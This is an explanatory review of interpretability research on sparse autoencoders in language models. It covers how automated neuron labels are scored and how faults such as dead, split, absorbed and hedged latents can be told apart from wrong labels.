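# Telling a wrong label from a wrong unit when an interpretation of a neural network fails

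## Units, labels and why a bad score does not say which is wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer and end in an output such as the next word of a text or the name of the animal in a photograph. Because the network stores nothing in words, a researcher picks out a piece of it and attaches a description, such as "this neuron responds to dogs".

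An interpretation pairs a piece of the network, the *unit*, with words that describe it, the *label*. It claims both that the unit makes sense to explain on its own and that the label fits what the unit responds to or does. Suppose a neuron labelled "dog" does not activate on a photograph of a poodle. The label may be wrong, because the neuron responds only to long-haired dogs. Or the unit may be a poor choice, because the network spreads its representation of dogs over several neurons and this one holds an arbitrary share. The test may also be at fault, because the photograph is too blurred to show a dog.

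*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly, as any part of a network that can have a meaning of its own and whose activity on a given input is a single number. That covers a neuron, a channel of an image network, and a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons. Research on circuits, which traces how the parts of a network work together on a task, adds attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. Oikarinen and colleagues define a label as a readable approximation to the function from inputs to the unit's activity. It should tell a reader which inputs make the unit fire and which do not. Some units are hard to label this way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports one that pushes a language model towards words about reputation.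 The text that activates it has no simple description, so its label has to describe its effect instead.

Papers often use "feature" to mean both a unit and a property that the network represents, whether or not any unit captures it. The two need separate names because the question is whether they match. Here, *model feature* means the property.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious units to label because the architecture supplies them, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that *superposition* is the cause. A layer with $d$ neurons has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than $d$ properties must therefore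 give some of them overlapping directions, and each neuron ends up contributing to many directions. The network can tolerate the overlap if few of the properties are present in any one input, because then they seldom interfere.

If this is right, the better units are directions, and the problem is to find them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few unknown vectors, $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, where the $g_j$ are the model features and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that searches for the $g_j$. In its usual form it has two steps:

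$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list of numbers, $f$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of $f$ is a *latent*, and a latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one direction per latent (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), in proportion to how strongly each latent fires. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias terms $b$ to minimise

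$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|f\|_1$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, that adds up the activity of all the latents and pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used SAEs that drop the penalty and keep only the 32 most active latents. The dictionaries are large. The one that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined in *DECODE* turns the 3,584 activation values at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, into 16,384 latents.

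The SAE's loss has no term for human concepts or for what later layers of the network do with the activations. The hope is that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from few parts will have found the parts the network uses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that a neuron belongs to the model, whereas a latent is a learned approximation to something in the model, and the approximation can be poor. Either may be unhelpful to explain, but a latent may also be an artefact of the SAE's training.

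*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) stresses that the encoder determines when a latent fires, while the decoder determines which direction it adds back. Most labels are based on the text that makes a latent fire, so they describe the encoder's role and may not fit the decoder's.

### From text to label to score

An SAE with 16,384 latents needs 16,384 labels, so researchers use language models to write them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. Work on SAEs has largely kept the same steps.

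Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models they studied and recorded where each latent fired. They then gave a selection of those passages to an *explainer*, the language model that writes the label. Each passage was 32 tokens long, with markers around the activating tokens and the strength of each activation listed underneath. In one set of samples in their prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so it is easy to guess that the latent fires on idioms. They instructed the explainer to keep the label short and not to list alternatives. Finally, a *scorer*, which may be the same language model or another, receives the label and predicts the latent's activity on further passages. Better predictions give a higher score.

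The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating passages lead to specific labels that miss much of the weaker activity, while a sample from the whole range of activation strengths can lead to labels too broad to mean much.

There are three common ways to score. In *simulation*, the oldest, the scorer predicts a strength $s_i$ for every token $i$, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_i$:

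$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(s_i - \mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. Simulation is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no tasks, on the view that a label should work as a classifier that separates firing from silence. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those on which the latent fires somewhere. Given a label about the tight end position in American football, it should pick a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and pass over one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, the latent fires somewhere in every passage, but only some passages have the markers around the right tokens, and the scorer must tell which. A label that captures the topic of a passage and misses the triggering word can do well at detection and badly at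 fuzzing.

The scoring methods agree only partly. Across 600 latents, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, and of 0.44 between detection and simulation. The same label on the same latent can therefore get a good score from one method and a mediocre one from another.

A low score is hard to interpret even when the label is available. Cunningham and colleagues listed the labels and simulation scores of the first five latents in one dictionary. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the predictions were slightly inversely related to the actual activations. GPT-4 may have missed what activates this latent, or the latent may not respond to anything coherent. The paper's main comparison is ambiguous in the same way.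 In early layers the latents scored far above the alternatives, which included neurons and principal components, but the advantage shrank deeper in the network and was minimal in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues offered two explanations, both consistent with the scores. SAEs may work less well in later layers, or the automatic labelling may work less well there because later latents are more complex and often easier to describe by their effect on the output.

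### Precision and recall

Write $A$ for the set of inputs on which a unit fires and $C$ for the set of inputs that its label fits. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Recall is the share of the unit's firing that the label covers. Precision is the share of the label's cases on which the unit fires. A label that is too broad lowers precision, and one that is too narrow lowers recall. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column below is intersection over union, $|A \cap C| / |A \cup C|$.

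| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog".

Some papers swap precision and recall. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) and *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) treat the unit as the classifier and the concept as the truth it should detect. A latent that misses some cases of its concept then has low recall, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues would say its label has low precision. The calculation is the same, but the first wording implies that the unit is at fault and the second that the label is.

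Automated labels tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they have high recall and low precision. In its example, a latent fires on the token "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the explainer will probably leave that condition out, and the label will still get a perfect score because the test passages also lack any "Tom" without "Hello" before it. In an informal check, about half of the labels were close to perfect and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

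### One score, two faults

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain a word starting with S. A latent fires on 80 of those 100 and nowhere else, and the explainer labels it "words starting with S". The label fits all 80 passages on which the latent fires, so its recall is 1.0. The latent fires on 80 of the 100 passages that the label fits, so the label's precision is 0.8.

The 20 misses could have two explanations. The unit may be sound and the label too broad. For example, if those 20 passages contain only lower-case s-words, the latent tracks capital S, and the label "words starting with a capital S" would bring the precision to 1.0. The other possibility is that the label names the right property, but the latent fails to fire in those 20 passages even though the model still represents the initial S there. The fault would then be in the dictionary, and a new label would only describe it, not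 fix it.

Both wrong labels and wrong units occur. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case l and another for tokens starting with a capital L. Each is easy to label correctly, but "starts with L" would be too broad for either. They also found a latent, number 6510, that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and a simple classifier trained on the activations can identify its first letter, so the activations do contain that information. A different latent, which fires on the word "short", carries it.

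A better formula for the score would not tell these cases apart. Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost all existing scores are functions $s(a, c)$ of two lists. The list $a$ records the unit's activity on each input, and $c$ records how well the label fits each input. In the example, $a$ contains 80 ones and $c$ contains 100. The two explanations differ in a third list, $m$, which would record where the model represents the property that the latent tracks. This list equals $a$ if the label is too broad, and $c$ if the unit has a hole. The formula does not include $m$, so precision, correlation and intersection over union are each the same under both explanations. To choose between them, a researcher has to learn something about $m$, or hold one of the two claims fixed while varying the other.

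The test can also mislead because in practice the scorer supplies $c$, and scorers make mistakes. If only 80 passages had contained a word starting with S but the scorer had marked 100, the precision would still have been 0.8, with nothing wrong in the unit or the label. Sampling can also hide a fault. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of firing and silent passages. With 80 of each from the example, the silent sample would contain fewer than two of the 20 misses on average, so a perfect scorer would reach about 99% accuracy despite the fault in the unit or the label.

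Tian and colleagues (2025) warn that when a test relies on labels, a latent that fails to fire where it should can look just like a latent with "an inaccurate description". Paulo and Belrose (2025) write that the standard method makes it hard to separate "the actual interpretability of the latents" from the writing and scoring of their labels.

Finding a better label can show that the old label was wrong, not the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents and their labels, listed under web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, but text written to fit a new label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its core objects, activated it strongly. The old label was too broad, and the latent was sound enough to support a better one. Failing to find a better label is weaker evidence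 that the unit is at fault, because the search may have been poor.

A good score does not show that the unit or the label is right either. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of all tokens. A random sample of test passages will probably contain neither. A scorer given the label "Socrates" will then correctly predict no activation on every passage, so the label gets a perfect score even though it omits half of what this polysemantic latent does.

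### What would make a unit wrong

Calling a gap in a latent's firing a hole assumes some idea of what the latent should have been. Without such a standard, no unit is ever wrong, because any pattern of firing has a label that describes it exactly. "Words starting with S, except 'short'" could describe a latent with perfect precision and recall. In the extreme, a label can list the inputs one by one. Kim and colleagues report a real case where the label needs an exception. Latent 13143 in their SAE fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while latent 13256 fires on "state". "Words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" fits latent 13143 well. An expert who read the activating passages of both latents side by side judged the boundary arbitrary and blamed the SAE, although each latent's label, taken alone, was faithful.

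The usual prompts implicitly set a standard for units. An explainer that must write a short label that lists no alternatives will struggle to describe an odd unit exactly, so odd units tend to get low scores. Whoever writes the prompt therefore decides how much contrivance to allow. Puri and colleagues allow a great deal, since their framework lets a unit encode several unrelated topics, provided that the label describes them all.

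One explicit standard, from Zhang and Wang, is a one-to-one correspondence between units and human concepts, with every concept covered and no unit unused. Latent 13143 fails, since nobody has a concept of sta-words without "state". The standard suits explaining things to people, but it depends on how finely one divides up concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has to merge or omit some concepts, and one with more has to duplicate concepts or leave latents unused. Nobody knows the right number for a given layer. The standard also counts against any unit that tracks something the network uses but people have no word for. Paulo and Belrose relax this requirement by counting a latent as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which passages activate it, even if no short phrase captures the pattern.

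Another standard is economy, under which a unit is wrong if it makes the whole description of the network's activity needlessly long. The description consists of the labels, written once, and a record of which latents fire on each input. An exception, as in "S, except 'short'", lengthens the label but can shorten the record. Naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits. Each time the word "short" occurs, the record for a dictionary with a complete S latent has to list two latents, which takes 28 bits, while the record for a dictionary whose S latent skips "short" lists only one. Over a large body of text this saving outweighs a few extra words in a label, so the latent with the exception is better by this standard. But that result depends on how the record is encoded. Since "short" always starts with S, a smarter code can leave out the S latent whenever it lists the latent for "short", and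 the complete dictionary then needs no extra bits.

For claims about what a network represents, the most directly relevant standard is that a unit should match a variable the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues applied this standard when they asked that, for every model feature $g_j$, the dictionary contain a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. It also supports the criticism of latent 6510, because the evidence there was that the model can spell "short" and that switching off the latent for that word impairs the model's answer about the first letter. In a real network, however, the $g_j$ are unknown, and there may not even be a unique set of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists it as an open question whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition. If several serve equally well, a latent can be wrong relative to one and right relative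 to another. The standard is easiest to apply in an artificial setting, where the researcher has put the model features in by hand and can check each latent against them.

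## Experiments with a known answer: dead, split and absorbed latents

Researchers have no list of the model features in a language model, but for a few concepts they know the right answer. Anyone can check whether a word starts with S, and a model that can spell must represent that fact somehow. If a latent tracks the initial S but does not activate on some S-words, and a researcher can show that the model still represents the letter there, the latent is at fault. Experiments of this kind have revealed splitting and absorption, and experiments on artificial data have revealed a related fault, hedging. Dead latents are simpler, and researchers can find them without testing for any concept.

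### Dead latents

A dead latent never or almost never fires, usually because a latent learns only from inputs on which it fires. When the ReLU function outputs zero, it also blocks the gradient, the signal used to adjust weights during training, so a latent whose encoder points away from all the activations gets no updates. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each token, the same happens to any latent that is never among the top $k$.

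To test whether a latent is dead, we count its firings, and the only difficulty is deciding how many tokens to count over. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) mark a latent as dead once it has not fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. That threshold is sensible for triggering a repair during training, but it cannot distinguish a dead latent from a rare one. A latent that fires on average once per million tokens would have about an 85% chance of not firing in 164,000 tokens. As a rule of thumb, if a latent does not fire in $N$ tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its firing rate is below $3/N$. That limit is one in 55,000 for 164,000 tokens, and about one in 3.3 million for 10 million tokens. Real firings also cluster in a few documents. For example, a latent for the Dart programming language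 would look dead in a sample of novels, however large, so a sample can give weaker evidence than its token count suggests.

A dead latent has nothing to label. Nearly dead latents cause more trouble, because an explainer given three or four passages will find something they have in common. Testing the label on randomly drawn text will rarely refute it, as with the imagined latent for Socrates and Los Angeles.

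The standard remedy for dead latents is an extra loss term. After the SAE has reconstructed an activation vector, this term trains the most promising dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, $x - \hat{x}$, which pulls them towards directions that the live latents miss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use this term for TopK-style SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own firing threshold, they add a small penalty that grows with how far a dead latent falls below its threshold. The remedy works less well in very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that these SAEs took much longer to bring their dead latents into use, especially with large dictionaries, and that some never fully did.

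### Splitting

Splitting spreads one model feature over several latents, each covering part of it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. The loss favours splitting whenever the dictionary has room for more latents, because a "punctuation" latent reconstructs only what all the marks share and leaves the comma's own part as error, while a "comma" latent reconstructs both parts and still counts as one active latent.

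Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a *k-sparse probe*, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and then fit a new probe to the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They score it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If F1 rises by more than 0.03 when $k$ goes up by one, they count the added latent as part of a split. For the letter L, in the SAE with separate latents for l and L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, there was no such jump. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates these cases, so the exact value matters little. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

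When a feature splits, it is easy to give one of the resulting latents too broad a label, such as "starts with L" for the lower-case latent, but a narrower label fixes this. A worse mistake is to search the dictionary for a punctuation latent, find none, and conclude that the model has no general representation of punctuation. According to the paper on Matryoshka SAEs, the general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour, and relabelling the comma latent would not recover it.

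### Absorption and the first-letter task

In absorption, a general latent remains but fails to activate on some of its cases, because a more specific latent represents its direction there. Chanin and colleagues found this with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They then trained a linear probe for each letter to read the initial from the activations at the unsolved word, here "dog". The probes provide the known answer, because they show which words' activations contain the letter in readable form. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2.

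No SAE had letter latents that matched the probes. Latent 6510, the S latent with the gap at "short", reached an F1 of 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds only to variants of that word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it detects, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero impairs the model's answer because of this component. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

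To measure how often this happens, they proceed letter by letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the splitting test, so that an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent although the probe identifies the letter.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the model's score for the right letter, relative to the average wrong letter.
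4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0, and if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher in sparser ones. Tian and colleagues, who measure sensitivity without an answer key, also find that latents become less sensitive as dictionaries widen. The layer made no clear difference. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, both with the usual activity penalty and with TopK. Making an SAE less sparse, so that more latents are active per token on average (a higher L0), reduces absorption. The letter latents then miss fewer words that start with their letter, but they begin to fire on words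 that start with other letters.

These rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where two or three latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the information about the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changes at the word's position have no effect.

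The labels on both latents look fine. The passages that most activate latent 6510 are all S-words, so "starts with S" is a natural label. "The word 'short'" accurately describes when latent 1085 fires, but leaves out the initial S that its decoder adds. A researcher who switches off latent 6510 to test whether the model uses initial letters will find that the model still identifies the S in "short", and may wrongly conclude that it spells that word by other means.

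### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a parent direction $p$, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of tokens, and a child direction $c$, such as "short", is present on 2% and never occurs without $p$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. One dictionary has the latents $p$ and $c$, and the other has $p$ and $p + c$.

| Token contains | Share of tokens | Active latents, $\{p,\ c\}$ | Active latents, $\{p,\ p+c\}$ |
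|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ only | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| $p$ and $c$ | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Average per token | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so the error term of the loss is the same for both, but the sparsity term is lower for the absorbed one. The absorbed dictionary needs an encoder that keeps the first latent inactive when the child is present, which it can do by using the direction $p - c$ for that latent. On a token with only the parent, $(p - c)\cdot p = 1$ and the latent fires. On a token with both, $(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 0$ and it does not fire.

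Chanin and colleagues prove that training can get there gradually. Let the encoder directions be $p - \delta c$ and $c$, and the decoder directions $p$ and $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the summed activity that the penalty charges for is

$$0.08 + 0.02\,(2 - \delta) = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof allows the decoder direction $c + \delta p$ to grow longer than one, which most SAE training forbids. Under that restriction, absorption still lowers the loss, but by less. At $\delta = 1$, the second latent has to fire with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the total is about 0.108, still below 0.12.

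Trained SAEs behaved as the algebra predicts. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but produced the absorbed pair when one could occur only together with another. Letting the parent's strength vary a little produced partial absorption. On one input with both parent and child at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22, and when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the latent did not fire. TopK SAEs have no activity penalty but also absorb, because the slot that absorption frees can be used to reduce error elsewhere.

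### When the number of active latents is wrong

*Hedging* can occur whenever concepts are correlated, even without the hierarchy that absorption needs. An SAE that has too few latents, or may activate too few at a time, can lower its error by mixing parts of several model features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five known directions, with two present on average and one positively correlated with each of the others. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five. With L0 set to 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary even though they had initialized it there. The latents for the other four directions each picked up a component of the correlated direction. When they made the correlations negative, these latents picked up a negative component instead. They suggest that in a language model a latent for French poetry could end up with a negative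 component of "Harry Potter".

The wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one here. A larger test used 50 directions with a true L0 of 11 and limited the SAE to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary in this case.

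The true L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the decoder. If latents are clean, most of their directions should have almost no overlap with an arbitrary activation vector, and mixing increases the overlap. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell much below 200, and probes that used a few latents also did best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100. The first-letter results suggest a lower L0, since the letter latents had their best F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones. The two findings come from different SAE types and tasks, and the best L0 may differ from latent to latent. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were becoming cleaner while others became more mixed.

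Too high a price on activity can also merge a whole family of concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model each child, such as "apple" or "pear", as a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that belongs to it alone. Each active latent costs $\lambda$. When $k$ children are present, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper once

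$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.2 for two children and 0.125 for five, so children that appear in larger groups merge sooner. TopK SAEs trained on such data switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the parent replaces its children, whereas the latent for "short" absorbed its parent. An explainer could accurately label the resulting latent "fruit" even though the dictionary would no longer have separate latents for apples and pears.

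Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, put these cases into one framework. The *rate* $R$ is the average number of active latents, the *distortion* $D$ is the reconstruction error, and polysemanticity $P$ measures how far the latents are from lining up with single concepts:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

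where $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and the $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions. For the dictionary $\{p,\ p + c\}$, the first latent contributes 0 and the second ½, so $P = 0.25$. Bringing $P$ down to zero with the same error costs 0.02 more active latents per token. The general theorem is that a stricter limit on $P$ can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion. That follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stricter limit only removes candidates.

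Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It can represent $j$ and $k$ and leave out $i$, or it can hedge by using one latent for $i + j$ together and one for $k$. With up to two latents active, hedging gives the lower error exactly when more than half of the inputs that contain $j$ also contain $i$. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence drives hedging and that correlation is only a proxy for it. With three independent concepts, each present on 60% of inputs, leaving one out gives an error of 0.60 and merging two gives 0.48, so hedging has the lower error even at zero correlation. In language, though, most concepts are rare. If a concept that appears on 1% of inputs also appears on more than half of the inputs that contain another concept, the two are strongly correlated, so the co-occurrence and correlation accounts will mostly agree in practice.

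Mencattini and colleagues also used the trade-off to test scores for SAEs. If one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower error than another, they expect it to be more polysemantic. Among public TopK SAEs for Gemma, the automated label score ranked 89% of such pairs in the wrong order, and the absorption score did about as well as chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theorem applies to the best possible SAE at each budget, not to particular pairs of trained SAEs. Still, it is another reason not to take a good label score as proof of a good unit.

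### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE found the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paired SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M and 30% of their 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

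A latent can have a good label and still not reappear under a different seed. One unshared latent had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest match under the other seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well.

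Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing. They matched latents on the decoder alone and found more agreement. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often and contributed much less to the reconstruction. Their labels were also more likely to mention a substring (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable latents).

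Latents that are unstable between training runs can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many equally good ways. Similarly, GPT-2's unstable latents from one run span much the same region as those from another. In such cases the region is real but the direction of each latent within it is arbitrary, so the mistake is to treat one direction as the unit.

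Agreement between seeds does not prove that a latent is right either. Training favors absorption in every run, so every seed could produce a latent that wrongly fails to fire on "short".

The amount of training data has a similar effect to the seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes. In one moderately aligned pair, the small-sample SAE's latent was labelled as being about medical topics, and its match as being about mathematical expressions and code.

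### What the remedies achieve

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues use, the first 512 of 16,384 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. A small group has no room for a latent for "short", so its S latent has to fire on that word. Zhang and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did best at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, a public suite of tests that includes absorption. They also predict that these SAEs keep general concepts but lose their details more easily. Because the parent latent is already active, each child must reduce the reconstruction error by more than the sparsity penalty it adds, so the SAE drops the child once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2$. For two children, that is half the usual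 threshold.

Training on more data does not eliminate absorption. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on a fraction of the tokens often showed less absorption than the reference trained on 500 million.

Disagreement between seeds depends strongly on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues report these figures for GPT-2, where explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

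| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The oldest type of SAE is by far the most repeatable but reconstructs worst. Longer training helps TopK SAEs only up to a point, since about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling latents from several SAEs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pool, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It contained few unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. To deal with splitting, researchers who study circuits often group related latents by hand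 into supernodes instead of changing the dictionary.

### Is splitting an error at all?

Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem, since whether one latent for L is more useful than two depends on the question being asked. Paulo and Belrose go further and treat any dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, without claiming that it lists the features the model truly uses. On that view, a comma latent labeled "commas" is a success whether or not the dictionary also has a latent for punctuation in general.

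The objection is that researchers then have to choose a dictionary width. A small dictionary may contain one latent for punctuation and a large one three latents for particular marks, and all four may have perfect labels. Whether "the model represents punctuation" is true would depend on the width a researcher happened to train. Reconstruction error cannot settle the choice, because wider dictionaries nearly always reconstruct better.

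One reply is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. The result depends on how length is measured. Mencattini and colleagues count only the active latents and ignore the size of the dictionary, so splitting can continue until every word has its own latent. Counting bits sets a limit, because naming a latent takes more bits in a larger dictionary. It takes 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, against 14 in one of 16,384. At 64 active latents per token, the smaller dictionary needs $64 \times 14 = 896$ bits, leaving aside how strongly each latent fires. The larger one needs the same number of bits at 56 active latents, since $56 \times 16 = 896$. At equal error, then, the finer latents shorten the description only if they reduce the number of active latents by more than eight per token. This is a principled limit on splitting, but the model may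 well use a variable that the shortest description leaves out.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) dispute that there is a choice of dictionary to make. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features and that every combination of features can occur, and they prove that only one efficient dictionary then exists. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many active latents as the efficient one on some inputs. If the theory holds, larger SAEs should keep the latents of smaller ones, and a parent latent that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it along with its children.

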